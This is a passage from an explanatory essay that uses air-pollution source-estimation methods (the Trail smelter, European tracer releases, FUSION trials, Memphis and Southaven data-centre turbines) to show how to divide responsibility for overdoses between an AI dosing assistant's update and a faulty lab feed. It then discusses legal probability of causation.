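These figures are too uncertain to be of much use. The investigators estimate the feed's effect by taking a difference of 3 between two uncertain numbers and multiplying it by 5. Doubling clinic 2's figure doubles its standard error to 2, and combining that with clinic 3's standard error of 1 gives √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. Multiplying by 5 raises the standard error to about 11. The standard error for the update is about 9. If clinic 2 had recorded 6 extra overdoses per 1,000 instead of 7, the estimates would have been 7 for the update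 and 5 for the feed.

Modellers call such a problem ill-conditioned, meaning that a small change in the readings causes a large change in the answer. The problem arises here because the two clinics had the causes in nearly the same proportions, 1 to 1 at clinic 2 and 1 to 0.8 at clinic 3. Adding more clinics helps only if their proportions differ. Investigators can calculate how much they would help before collecting any new data, since the standard errors depend on the exposures and the size of the error but not on the number of overdoses.

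| Clinics used | Standard error for the update | Standard error for the feed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| 2, 3 and another clinic exposed like clinic 3 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 2, 3 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All four | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Clinic 1's records help most in separating the effects of the update from those of the feed, because the clinic had the update without the feed. If the investigators have time to request only one more set of records, they should request clinic 1's.

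Buchman and Fattal (2020), in *Adaptive degenerate space method for source term estimation*, apply similar reasoning to gas detectors. In one of their simulations, two detectors picked up gas, and the readings fitted two possible source locations about 1,700 metres apart. Two other detectors had recorded nothing, and those zero readings ruled out the false location. Buchman and Fattal place each new detector where it will probably eliminate at least four-fifths of the remaining candidate locations. The investigators could use zero readings as well. A clinic that had the faulty feed throughout but no rise in overdoses would be strong evidence that the feed alone does little harm, so they should also collect records from clinics without a problem.

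An investigator with only clinics 2 and 3 might try to repair the answer by ruling out negative effects. Least squares then gives 0 for the update and 13.8 for the feed. If the investigator treats the 0 as certain, the feed's standard error falls to 1.1, which looks precise. But clinic 1 had 5 extra overdoses per 1,000 with the update and no faulty feed, so the 0 is almost certainly wrong. Ruling out negative effects removes a number that looks impossible, but it adds no information about how to divide the overdoses between the update and the feed. The zero at Trail was a similar warning sign.

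The limit is also easier to justify for a smelter, which can't emit a negative amount, than for an update to a dosing assistant, which might well prevent some overdoses.

### Adding prior knowledge

Least squares gives a single best answer. Bayesian methods instead give a probability to every possible set of source strengths, and they can include evidence from outside the readings. García, Hosseini and Stockie (2018), in *Simultaneous model calibration and source inversion in atmospheric dispersion models*, set out the rule for the Trail smelter. Leaving out a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, it is:

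posterior = likelihood × prior

The prior is the probability of particular source strengths before anyone looks at the readings. The likelihood is the probability of getting those readings if the strengths were correct, and it falls as the gap between predicted and actual readings grows. The posterior is the probability of the strengths after taking the readings into account.

García and colleagues based their prior for zinc on engineers' estimates of emissions from each source. They treated the engineers' figure as the most likely value, assigned a 1% probability to the true value being more than three times as large, and ruled out negative emissions.

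If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, a formula gives the posterior exactly. The formula doesn't apply when source strengths can't be negative, so modellers use sampling instead. In a simple version, the computer starts with a guess at the source strengths, changes it at random and compares the posterior probabilities of the old and new guesses. It always accepts a more probable guess, and accepts a less probable one with a chance equal to the new guess's probability divided by the old one's. After many thousands of steps, the share of them spent near a value approximates the posterior probability that the source strength is near that value.

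The investigators could also use this approach if they had data from only clinics 2 and 3 but had other evidence about the update's effect. For example, they might re-run ordinary cases on the old and new models, allow for the overdoses that pharmacists would catch, and conclude that the update adds 5 per 1,000, give or take 2. Someone else might argue for 10, give or take 2. The table gives the posterior mean under each prior, assuming no prior knowledge about the feed.

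| Prior for the update | Clinics 2 and 3: update, feed | All four clinics: update, feed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ± 2 | 4.7, 8.2 | 4.9, 8.1 |
| 10 ± 2 | 9.5, 2.6 | 5.8, 7.1 |

With two clinics, the estimate for the update is almost the same as the prior, and the choice of prior determines which cause looks worse. With four, there are enough readings to bring the two answers close together. A prior can therefore make up for weak readings, but the answer is then only as good as the evidence behind the prior. An investigator should repeat the calculation with a different prior and report both answers if they disagree. Buchman and Fattal point out that Bayesian methods would not help without prior knowledge, because causes that fit the readings equally well would remain equally probable.

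### What the later Trail studies found

Hosseini and Stockie (2016), in *Bayesian estimation of airborne fugitive emissions using a Gaussian plume model*, used sampling to estimate the smelter's lead emissions over a month in 2013. They divided the site into seven suspected source areas. Their data came from 30 dust jars, an air sampler and a more expensive instrument that measured lead every hour.

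Hosseini and Stockie estimated a total of 46 tonnes a year when they allowed negative emissions and 55 when they did not, each with a 90% range of about 8 tonnes either way. A separate study by the company had found 45 tonnes, which they regard as close enough to increase their confidence. It is close in practical terms, but it falls just outside the range of 47 to 63 tonnes around the 55-tonne estimate, which is the more realistic of the two.

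The hourly instrument was essential. Without it, and with emissions assumed steady, the calculation greatly overestimated emissions from a loading area and failed to identify the area beside the smelter building as a major source. An hourly reading can be matched to the wind at that hour, while a jar holds only a month's total. Hosseini and Stockie add that without such data, the posterior for emissions over time is very similar to the prior. The investigators could likewise count overdoses by week. If the update and the unit error began in different weeks, the weekly counts might separate their effects even at a single clinic.

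The choice of forward model also mattered a great deal. In *Airborne contaminant source estimation using a finite-volume forward solver*, Hosseini and Stockie (2016) reanalyzed the zinc jar measurements from June 2002, building the exposure matrix with two models. One was the plume formula. The other divided the air into a three-dimensional grid and followed the zinc from cell to cell, so a plume could bend as the wind changed.

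| Forward model | Estimated zinc emissions, tonnes per year |
|---|---|
| Plume formula | 163 ± 31 |
| Three-dimensional grid | 116 ± 18 |

The engineers estimated 125 tonnes. The grid model's total came closer to that figure, but the model ranked the two largest sources in the opposite order. A company that wanted to repair the worst source first would have had to choose between the engineers' ranking and the model's.

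The grid model is probably better than the plume formula, because it includes changes in the wind that the formula leaves out. Hosseini and Stockie take the grid model's narrower range as a sign that it is better, but this is weak evidence. Each range was calculated as if its forward model were correct, so neither includes the 47-tonne difference between the two models' estimates. Lushi and Stockie had also used a plume formula for the same month and got 92 tonnes, with different assumptions about the weather and different processing of the wind data.

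### When the number of sources is unknown

The Trail studies began with a list of suspected sources. An investigator who doesn't know how many sources there are has a harder problem because, as Brännström and Persson explain, the number of quantities to estimate is also unknown. One solution is reversible-jump sampling, in which the computer repeatedly revises a guess about the sources and can add or remove a source as it does so. The share of guesses with two sources approximates the probability that there are two. *Locating and quantifying gas emission sources using remotely obtained concentration data* (2012) uses this method to estimate the number of gas sources, their positions and emission rates, and the background level of gas in the air.

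Four clinics provide too few readings for such a search, but the investigators can check their assumption that the overdose rate would have stayed at 2 per 1,000 without the two faults. If they treat this background rate as a third unknown, least squares estimates it at 2.6, with a standard error of 1.0. The estimates for the update and the feed become 4.4 (1.2) and 7.7 (1.7). The background estimate is within one standard error of 2, which is mildly reassuring because an unsuspected cause that affected every clinic equally would have raised it.

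This test could not detect a cause that always accompanied the update. For example, the vendor might have changed the system prompt at the same clinics, for the same share of recommendations. The two causes would have identical columns in the exposure matrix, and no calculation on these readings could separate them. The investigators would have to find the change in the vendor's records and test it by replay.

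### Where the comparison with air pollution fails

Hosseini and Stockie's grid model tracks zinc from chimneys and requires the amount that lands on the ground to equal the amount that leaves the air. This limits the possible answers, because the ground can't collect more zinc than the sources emitted. AI harms have no conserved quantity like this. One wrong kidney reading in a patient's record might cause five overdoses or none, and an overdose that a pharmacist prevents doesn't happen somewhere else instead. The investigators therefore can't check their estimates against a fixed total.

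People also react to an AI system's outputs, whereas zinc collecting in a jar doesn't affect the wind. After several overdoses, pharmacists at clinic 3 might start checking doses more carefully. The overdose rate would then fall even though the update and the feed were as dangerous as before, so the calculation would underestimate their effects. If staff had come to trust the assistant, they might check less, and the calculation would overestimate those effects. A separate analysis of the weeks before anyone noticed the problem would help, though it would have fewer overdoses to count.

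Another difference is that causes may multiply instead of adding. Two plumes add because one chimney's zinc doesn't alter the other's. But an updated model that relies more heavily on kidney readings would make a wrong reading more dangerous. Suppose that each fault multiplies the overdose rate, and that the update and the feed affected the same half of clinic 2's recommendations. In the best fit, the update multiplies the rate by about 3.4 and the feed by about 2.2. The predicted totals are 6.7, 8.5, 13.4 and 2.5 overdoses per 1,000, compared with the actual 7, 9, 13 and 4. This fits worse than adding the effects, mainly because of clinic 4, but with errors of about 1 per 1,000 the fit isn't bad enough to rule out multiplication.

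The two versions lead to very different advice for a clinic that has the old model and uses the faulty feed for every recommendation. If the effects add, the clinic would have about 10 overdoses per 1,000, and correcting the feed would prevent 8 of them. If they multiply, it would have only 4 or 5, and correcting the feed would prevent 2 or 3. The investigators could learn more by checking which of clinic 2's recommendations had both faults, because the overlap matters only if the effects multiply. If the faults affected different halves of the recommendations, multiplication would predict fewer than 6 overdoses per 1,000 there, which is hard to reconcile with the actual 9.

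The most serious weakness is that the clinics' exposure matrix is not derived from physics. The Trail matrix came from measured winds and well-tested equations for how particles move. The clinics' matrix contains only the share of recommendations that involved each fault, and the same share could lead to much more harm at a clinic with many kidney patients than at one whose patients are mostly young and healthy. The investigators could adjust for known differences between patients, but they have no equation for checking whether they have adjusted enough.

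Some air-quality methods depend less on modelling the wind. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo (2014) describe receptor models, which infer each source's contribution from several kinds of measurement at the monitors. The strontium at Trail served a similar purpose, and the investigators could look for a tracer of their own, such as overdoses of drugs that the kidneys don't clear. A kidney reading in the wrong unit should have little effect on the doses of those drugs, so if their overdoses also rose at clinic 3, the feed would be an unlikely explanation and the update a more likely one.

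Dispersion modellers can also release a known amount of harmless gas and check whether their method finds the source, but no clinic could deliberately cause overdoses to test its calculations.

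## How well source estimation has worked in practice

Test releases of real gas are valuable because many published tests of source estimation use simulated readings from the same forward model that the method then uses to estimate the source. *Quantifying the loss of information in source attribution problems* (2013) warns that this practice, which modellers call an "inverse crime", gives optimistic results.

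### A gas released over Europe

On 23 October 1994 the European Tracer Experiment began a 12-hour release of 340 kg of a harmless, easily detected chemical in north-western France. *Sparse and Smooth Prior for Bayesian Linear Regression* (2017) describes the network that tracked it, which had 168 ground stations in 17 countries, the farthest more than 2,000 km away.

Many teams have since tried to recover the release from the readings. One team, using every available station, got these results:

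| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Location | North-western France | 108 km from the true site |
| Start | 16:00 UTC | About 1 hour out |
| Duration | 12 hours | 21 hours |
| Rate | 7.95 grams per second | 4.28 grams per second |
| Total | 340 kg | 324 kg |

The estimated total was within 5% of the true value, but only because two large errors nearly cancelled. The estimated duration was 75% too long, and the estimated rate was 46% too low.

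Another team used Bayesian sampling and gave margins of error. Its estimate of the source's location was off by roughly 65 km, which was within its margins. But it estimated the release rate at 20 kg an hour, give or take 4, when the true average was 28.

A method that works on one release can also fail on the next. One technique estimated the amount of the 1994 release with better than 80% accuracy, but its estimate for the experiment's second release was off by a factor of about 7. The team that applied it thought poor measurements were a more likely cause than a poor wind model.

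### The FUSION blind test

In September 2007 an international team released propylene gas at a US Army test site and measured it with 100 sensors on a grid about 500 metres across. The organisers of this test, the FUSION Field Trial, then gave developers readings from only 4 or 16 sensors, without saying where the gas had come from or how much had been released. *Comparative Investigation of Source Term Estimation Algorithms* (Platt and Deriggi, 2010) describes the trial's 104 cases, each with one to four sources. Eight developers submitted 14 sets of answers.

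Platt and Deriggi calculated how often each set came close. The table gives the median across the sets.

| Accuracy | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Location within 100 metres | 46% |
| Location within 250 metres | 79% |
| Location within 500 metres | 94% |
| Amount within a factor of 2 | 34% |
| Amount within a factor of 5 | 62% |
| Amount within a factor of 10 | 77% |

Getting within 500 metres is a modest result on a grid of that width. More strikingly, the typical method got the amount wrong by more than a factor of 10 in nearly a quarter of cases. Even these figures may overstate how well some methods work, since several developers answered only part of the test and some chose the kinds of case they preferred. Where a case had several sources, the organisers compared only the average predicted location with the average true one, so a method could score well even if it misplaced every source.

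Most methods did no better with 16 sensors than with 4. The number of sensors noticeably affected only three sets of location estimates, and one of those got worse with more sensors. Replacing weather readings from 1 or 2 km away with readings from the middle of the grid also made little difference to most methods. The number of sources had a clearer effect on several methods.

Simpler cases gave much better results. *A least-squares inversion technique for identification of a point release* covers 11 of the FUSION trials, each with a single steady source. The average error in location was 23 metres and the largest was 57. Every estimate of the source's strength was within a factor of 1.6 of the true value. An investigator who knows that a harm had one steady cause can therefore expect much more accurate estimates from these methods than one who doesn't know how many causes there were.

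### When every candidate model is wrong

Investigators who don't know which forward model is right can try several at once. Ristic, Gunatilaka and colleagues (2018) did this in *Bayesian likelihood-free localisation of a biochemical source using multiple dispersion models*, with three models and 48 sensors in a 10-metre water channel where a thin tube released dye.

Their method doesn't need a formula for how likely each reading is. It works by trial and error:

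1. Pick one of the three models at random, along with a guess at the source's location and the other unknowns.
2. Use that model to predict the 48 readings.
3. Keep the guess if the predictions are close enough to the actual readings.
4. Once there are 1,000 guesses, demand a closer match and repeat, starting from the guesses that survived.

The surviving guesses show where the source probably is, and the share of them that came from each model approximates the probability that the model is right.

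Ristic and colleagues' method located the source very accurately in an empty channel. They then filled the channel with small blocks to imitate a city. The guesses the method kept formed two clusters, one from each of two models. Both clusters peaked in the wrong place, and the true location was in the tail of one of them. The most probable of the three models was also the most complicated, and its cluster peaked about 23 millimetres from the source.

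Ristic and colleagues conclude that none of the three models seems to have been correct. The probabilities could not show this, because they compare the models only with one another and always add up to 1. The clinics would have the same problem if they calculated the probabilities that the effects of the update and the feed add together or multiply. One version could get 90% and still be wrong. Trying several models still helped Ristic and colleagues, since a single model might have excluded the true location.

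### Ruthenium, caesium and CFC-11

Outside experiments, modellers rarely learn the true answer. They can only check whether other teams and other kinds of evidence agree.

In September and October 2017, monitors across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. No country admitted releasing it. One team used 473 readings to estimate the location, timing and amount of the release together. It also estimated the size of the error in its wind model instead of assuming it. Like other teams, it placed the source in the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at a plant called Mayak. Russian authorities denied that the plant was responsible. Later laboratory work found that the mix of ruthenium isotopes on European air filters matched reprocessed fuel from a Russian type of reactor. This is good supporting evidence because it doesn't depend on the wind.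 The amount was less certain, and an early French estimate ranged from 100 to 300 terabecquerels.

When the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan released radioactive material in March 2011, the location was known but the amount was hard to establish. Published estimates of the caesium-137 that reached the air ranged from about 9 to 37 petabecquerels. Much of it blew out over the Pacific, where there were few instruments. The highest estimate had an uncertainty range of 20 to 53 petabecquerels, while a later Japanese reconstruction arrived at about 10. If the later figure is right, the true amount was below that entire range.

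An international treaty had banned production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010, but global emissions began to rise after 2012. In 2019 an international team traced much of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, using readings from one station in South Korea and one in Japan. The team estimated that the region's annual emissions had grown by 7,000 tonnes, give or take 3,000, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. It could not locate the rest because many parts of the world had no suitable station.

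Other evidence supported this attribution. Investigators from an environmental group had already found Chinese factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Readings from the same two stations later showed that the region's emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level by 2019, after the Chinese government began acting against illegal production. This is probably the most successful of the three attributions, although its estimate of the amount emitted still had a margin of error of more than 40%.

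### Pollution from data-centre turbines

Dispersion models apply directly to AI when a data centre burns gas for electricity. The harm in that case comes from powering the computers rather than from what an AI system recommends.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, powered its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with 35 temporary gas turbines that had no permit, according to TIME. The company's environmental consultant, whom Willison quotes on his blog, said that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without one. In June 2025 the city published tests of ten pollutants that found no dangerous levels. Environmental lawyers replied that the tests had left out a key pollutant, as De Chant (2025), in *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions*, reports.

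The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are true* reports that a University of Memphis professor modelled the turbines' effects and concluded that they did not threaten local air quality if the company's claims were accurate. That condition matters because a sound forward model can still give a wrong prediction if its emissions inputs are wrong.

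Satellite readings don't depend on the company's claims. Researchers at the University of Tennessee analysed some for TIME and found that average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis had risen by 3% since June 2024, while the peak level right around the site had risen by 79%. A local plume can greatly increase the peak without much effect on the district average, so both sides could quote a true number from the same analysis. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the turbines' effect from that of a change in the weather.

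For its second data centre, Colossus 2, the company put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators treated them as mobile equipment, which exempted them from the permit and emission limits that apply to power plants. In March 2026 the regulators approved 41 permanent turbines with selective catalytic reduction, a system that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust. The civil rights organisation NAACP announced an appeal against that permit in April (NAACP, 2026).

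Residents' groups and their lawyers published their own figures. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) covers only the 41 permanent turbines. It estimates that they could raise fine particle levels by up to 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre in some communities and cause $30 million to $44 million in health damages a year. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* covers 33 of the temporary turbines, which it says could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

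### Ruling out other sources at Southaven

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, made the most thorough attempt to identify the source. They compared satellite readings from April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the previous two years. Nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines had risen by about half, relative to similar places farther away. They then tested other explanations:

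- **Regional weather.** None of 15 other cities in the same satellite images had a significant increase.
- **Existing city pollution.** They turned the images so that the wind always blew the same way, and found extra pollution downwind of the turbines. When they used the winds of 2024 or 2025 instead of 2026, the effect shrank to a sixth or less.
- **Nearby power plants.** Two plants that report their emissions every hour would have needed to emit about 75 times as much.
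- **Construction.** Levels had not risen at the site during building work before the turbines arrived, or at a data centre under construction in Louisiana.

The increase also grew as the company added turbines without catalytic reduction. Any one of these results might have another explanation, but it is hard to think of another source that would explain them all. The clinics could use the same approach by checking whether overdoses also rose where the update should have had no effect, such as at clinics that kept the old model.

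### Two estimates of the same emissions

The amount of NOx emitted is much less certain. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimated it from satellite images in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*. They averaged the images over two-week periods, subtracted the pollution present before the turbines, and used the wind speed to convert the remainder into an emission rate.

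Before relying on their first estimate for Southaven, 489 kg an hour, the researchers tested the method on seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys. Its estimates for those plants were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they multiplied the Southaven estimate by 1.78 to get 870 kg an hour.

Qiang and colleagues added up emissions turbine by turbine, using each one's capacity, running hours and expected emissions, and got 216 kg an hour. As a check, they made a second estimate from the amount of gas a pipeline was scheduled to deliver to the site.

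| Estimate | Nitrogen oxides, kg per hour |
|---|---|
| Permit limit for the 41 permanent turbines | 47 |
| Qiang and colleagues, turbine by turbine | 216 (162 to 269) |
| Qiang and colleagues, from gas deliveries | 181 to 309 |
| Earthjustice, potential emissions of 33 turbines | About 260 |
| Gauld and colleagues, before correction | 489 |
| Gauld and colleagues, after correction | 870 ± 165 |

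The two main estimates differ by a factor of 4, and their ranges don't overlap. They cover slightly different months, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. The correction explains only part of it, since even 489 is more than double 216. The correction may also not suit Southaven, because the seven test plants were in remote places with clean air around them. The turbines are on the edge of a city, where Gauld and colleagues had to subtract the background in a different way.

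The lower estimate has weaknesses too. The running hours came from the operator's own consultant and covered only June, so Qiang and colleagues had to extrapolate to the other months. They also assumed that the turbines ran at 80% of capacity, but assuming 100% would raise the estimate only to 269. The gas deliveries are better evidence against a much higher number. To emit 870 kg an hour on that much gas, the turbines would have to be three to five times dirtier than the similar ones whose test results Qiang and colleagues used.

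That makes the lower estimate more plausible. But both of Qiang and colleagues' calculations assume that the Southaven turbines are about as clean as turbines tested elsewhere, so both could be wrong for the same reason. Monitors in the chimneys would measure the actual emissions, but the regulators did not require any for the temporary turbines. The temporary turbines emitted about 5 times as much as the permit allows the permanent ones on the lower estimate, and about 19 times as much on the higher one.

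The gap between the emissions estimates also affects the estimated harm. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 early deaths a year, worth $49 million, with 82% of them outside Mississippi. Their model makes deaths proportional to emissions, so the satellite estimate would imply about 18. Using the link between pollution and death from a more recent study of American adults would raise the 4.4 to 8.5. These figures count only deaths from particles that form from nitrogen oxides. The Law Center's estimate of $30 million to $44 million for the cleaner, permanent turbines includes asthma and heart attacks, so it isn't comparable to the $49 million.

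### Why the amount is harder to recover

These cases suggest that source estimation is better at locating a source than at estimating how much it released. One reason is that doubling both the emission rate and the wind speed in the plume formula leaves every reading the same. Ristic and colleagues therefore treated the emission rate divided by the wind speed as a single unknown. Investigators can still locate the source from the pattern of readings across the sensors, but they need to know the wind speed to calculate the emission rate.

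A similar error could occur in the dosing case. The best estimate of the feed's effect was 8.2 extra overdoses per 1,000 recommendations that used it. Suppose that a quarter of those recommendations at every clinic had received the right unit, perhaps because the fault occurred only at certain hours. The effect would then be 8.2 / 0.75, or 10.9, extra overdoses per 1,000 wrong readings. The predicted number of overdoses at each clinic would be the same, so only the laboratory's messages, not the overdose counts, could show that some readings were correct.

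Errors in wind data are often a bigger problem than errors from the instrument. Gauld and colleagues report that wind speed is the main source of random error in their kind of estimate, and that this error can exceed 50% for a single satellite pass. Averaging over many weeks brought the random error below 20%, but averaging could not have removed the factor of 1.78, which affected every estimate in the same direction. Some evidence points the other way. Better weather data barely improved most methods in the FUSION trial, and bad measurements may have spoiled the second European release.

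Stated ranges have a mixed record, and there are too few cases here to estimate reliably how often they contain the true value. The Bayesian estimate for the 1994 release included the true location in its range but missed the true rate by more than twice the stated margin. The range for the highest Fukushima estimate excluded the later figure. At Southaven, at least one of the two ranges must be wrong. As at Trail, most of these ranges allow much less for errors in the forward model than for scatter in the readings. The standard errors for the update and the feed, 1.0 and 1.5, have the same limitation, so the clinics should treat them as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

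## From group rates to the cause of one person's harm

The four clinics' overdose counts suggest that the faulty laboratory feed caused about half of the 250 extra overdoses, but we can't tell from them which patients it harmed. The feed or the update may have caused the overdose of the patient at clinic 3, or it might have happened without either fault.

Courts face the same difficulty. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, separates general causation (whether an exposure can cause an injury in anyone) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's injury). In an example loosely based on a real lawsuit, a woman developed diabetes after taking Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. Studies of large groups could show that Lipitor can cause diabetes. But she was also overweight, had high blood pressure and a diabetic parent, and was at an age when diabetes becomes more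 common. Scientists seldom study the cause of one person's illness, so her expert had little to rely on except the same group studies.

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates the problem with an imagined trial of aspirin for headaches, in which 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without. Those rates are enough for Ann, who has a headache, to decide whether to take aspirin. But if she has already taken it and recovered, the trial can't show whether the aspirin was responsible, because nobody can observe whether she would have recovered without it.

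### Necessary and sufficient causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities for questions like Ann's:

- The **probability of necessity** applies to someone who had the suspected cause and suffered the harm. It is the probability that they would have escaped the harm without the cause.
- The **probability of sufficiency** applies to someone who had neither. It is the probability that the cause would have harmed them.
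- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency** applies to anyone in the group. It is the probability that they would suffer the harm with the cause and escape it without.

An injured patient who wants compensation needs the probability of necessity, while a hospital deciding whether a fault endangers its other patients is more interested in the probability of sufficiency.

Usually, none of these can be calculated exactly from group data. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) works out the narrowest ranges that different kinds of data allow.

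### From two rates to a probability

Take 1,000 recommendations that came from the updated model and used the faulty feed. The source estimates imply about 15 overdoses among them: 2 from the earlier rate, 4.8 from the update and 8.2 from the feed. With correct kidney readings there would have been about 6.8. Each recommendation belongs in one of four boxes, according to what would happen with each reading:

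| | Overdose with the correct reading | No overdose with the correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Overdose with the wrong reading** | a | b |
| **No overdose with the wrong reading** | c | d |

The probability of necessity is b / (a + b), the share of the actual overdoses that a correct reading would have prevented. The investigators don't know b, but they know two totals:

a + b = 15.0

a + c = 6.8

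Subtracting gives b − c = 8.2. If a wrong reading never protects anyone, c is 0 and b is 8.2. The probability of necessity is then the excess risk divided by the total risk, which is 8.18 / 15.03 = 0.54 before rounding. The same formula can be written as

1 − 1/RR,

where RR is the relative risk, the rate with the cause divided by the rate without it. Here RR is about 2.2.

But a wrong reading might sometimes protect a patient. Suppose the updated model would have overdosed someone with the correct reading, but the wrong one looked so absurd that the doctor ignored the assistant and worked out the dose by hand. If this happened twice in 1,000 recommendations, b would be 10.2 and the probability of necessity would be 0.68. In the extreme case, c is 6.8, a is 0, and the feed was necessary for every overdose. So unless we assume that the feed never protects anyone, the probability of necessity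 could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.

More overdoses of the same kind would not narrow that range, because nobody can give one patient both readings at the same moment. The upper bound falls below 1 only when the harm is common. For example, if 80% of people exposed to a cause suffer the harm and 40% of unexposed people do, the probability of necessity lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

The 0.54 is also an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.69 from sampling error alone. This interval allows for the tendency of the update's and the feed's estimated effects to err in opposite directions. The calculation assumes that the earlier rate of 2 per 1,000 is exact and that the two effects add.

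### The patient's own replay

The clinics have better evidence about the patient at clinic 3, whose log survived. When they re-ran the case, the assistant recommended an overdose in 59% of runs with the wrong unit and 11% of runs with the right one. The same formula gives (0.59 − 0.11) / 0.59 = 0.81, with a confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.88.

The table compares the two sources of evidence, assuming in both cases that the wrong unit never protects anyone.

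| Probability | From the clinics' rates | From the patient's replay |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Sufficiency | 0.008 | 0.54 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 0.008 | 0.48 |

The group figures average over everyone whose recommendation had both faults. Many of these patients have healthy kidneys, so the wrong unit does them little harm. This patient's weak kidneys put them in much more danger.

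Both figures for necessity can be right. Suppose that 9 of the 15 overdoses per 1,000 happened to patients like this one, for whom the probability that the feed was necessary is 0.81, and the other 6 happened to patients for whom it is about 0.15. The feed would then have been necessary for 7.3 + 0.9 = 8.2 of the 15, as the group rates imply.

For this patient, an investigator should prefer the replay if re-runs of ordinary cases match the recorded doses. The replay uses the patient's own kidney reading, drug and other details, and it doesn't depend on comparing different clinics. The group figure is still useful as a check, and it may be the best evidence available for the 36 injured patients without logs.

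The replay measures what the assistant recommended, but the patient's claim is about an injury. The 0.81 also applies to the injury if a pharmacist was equally likely to let an overdose through with either reading. But a pharmacist who also saw the wrong reading would have had less reason to object. If pharmacists caught half of the overdoses based on correct readings and none of those based on wrong ones, the probability would rise to 1 − 0.055/0.59, or 0.91.

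The answer also depends on how the assistant's random choices with the right unit would have related to those it actually made. If they would have been unrelated, the patient's probability of escaping an overdose would have been 0.89, whatever happened the first time. The figure of 0.81 is based on the assumption that any random choices that lead to an overdose with the right unit also lead to one with the wrong unit. Both figures are consistent with the two measured rates.

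The clinics can investigate this with software in a way they can't with patients. If the vendor can fix the random numbers, the clinics can run both readings with the same numbers and count how many overdoses disappear. But the count depends on how the software turns random numbers into words, so two versions with identical overdose rates could give different counts.

### Whether the risk has to double

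When a cause doubles a risk, half of the risk among exposed people is excess, so the probability of necessity is at least 0.5. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and some have based a rule on this arithmetic. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on a lawyer's blog, quotes *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 ruling about people who developed the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that a relative risk above 2 meant a chance of more than 50% that vaccination had caused a given case.

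Another ruling that Tortini quotes went further, holding that under California law, statistical studies offered to prove what caused one person's disease must show a relative risk above 2 to be useful to a jury. Some insurers also use a doubling of risk as a test when they decide whether a worker's cancer counts as an occupational disease, according to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population*.

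The reasoning in *Cook* is sound if nothing else explains the difference in risk. Tian and Pearl call it conservative, since the true probability may be higher than the formula gives. But a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that causation is unlikely. At 1.5, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0.33 to 1. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) credits this point to a 1989 work by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), Greenland complained that experts so often treated the excess share as the probability of causation that the error had entered legislation and judicial precedent.

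Robins and Greenland's objection is strongest when a cause makes a harm happen sooner. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the harm would have happened later or not at all. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the problem with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. Suppose one exposed person dies after 4 years and the unexposed twin after 8, while the other pair outlives a 10-year study. One person in each group has died, so the relative risk is 1 and the excess is zero, even though the exposure shortened the first person's life by four years. Comparing deaths per year lived helps only a little. It gives a ratio of 1.29 and an excess share of 0.22, although the exposure hastened the only death among the exposed.

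Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) defends the rule by arguing that researchers can calculate relative risks separately for different periods after exposure. This works well in the example of the twins, where one exposed person died during the first five years and no unexposed person did.

Group rates don't always show how likely it is that an exposure caused one person's harm. If unexposed people fall ill at a steady rate, and the exposure makes everyone fall ill in two-thirds of the time they otherwise would, the exposed fall ill at 1.5 times the unexposed rate. The excess is then a third of the exposed group's cases in every period, even though the exposure hastened all of them. The same figures would fit equally well if the exposure only caused additional cases.

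Tortini also argues that such possibilities don't relieve claimants of the burden of proof. That is a fair point about who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't lower the probability of causation. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer, is more convincing. It treats the formula as a lower bound to weigh with the other evidence, and holds that a relative risk below 2 does not by itself settle whether causation is more likely than not.

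Some argue for a stricter rule because the relative risk is only an estimate. *Causality and Association* (2007) reports a proposal to require that the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval exceed 2. The choice of rule would matter to a patient whose log was lost, because the relative risk of 2.2 from the clinics' rates passes the ordinary test, but its interval of about 1.7 to 3.3 fails the stricter one. The replay's relative risk of 5.4, with an interval of about 3.6 to 8.1, passes both.

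The timing objection matters little for the overdose itself, which either followed from a particular recommendation or didn't, but it could matter for the injury. If the patient's kidneys would have failed within a few years anyway, doctors would have to say whether the overdose made them fail sooner.

### The same calculation for heatwaves

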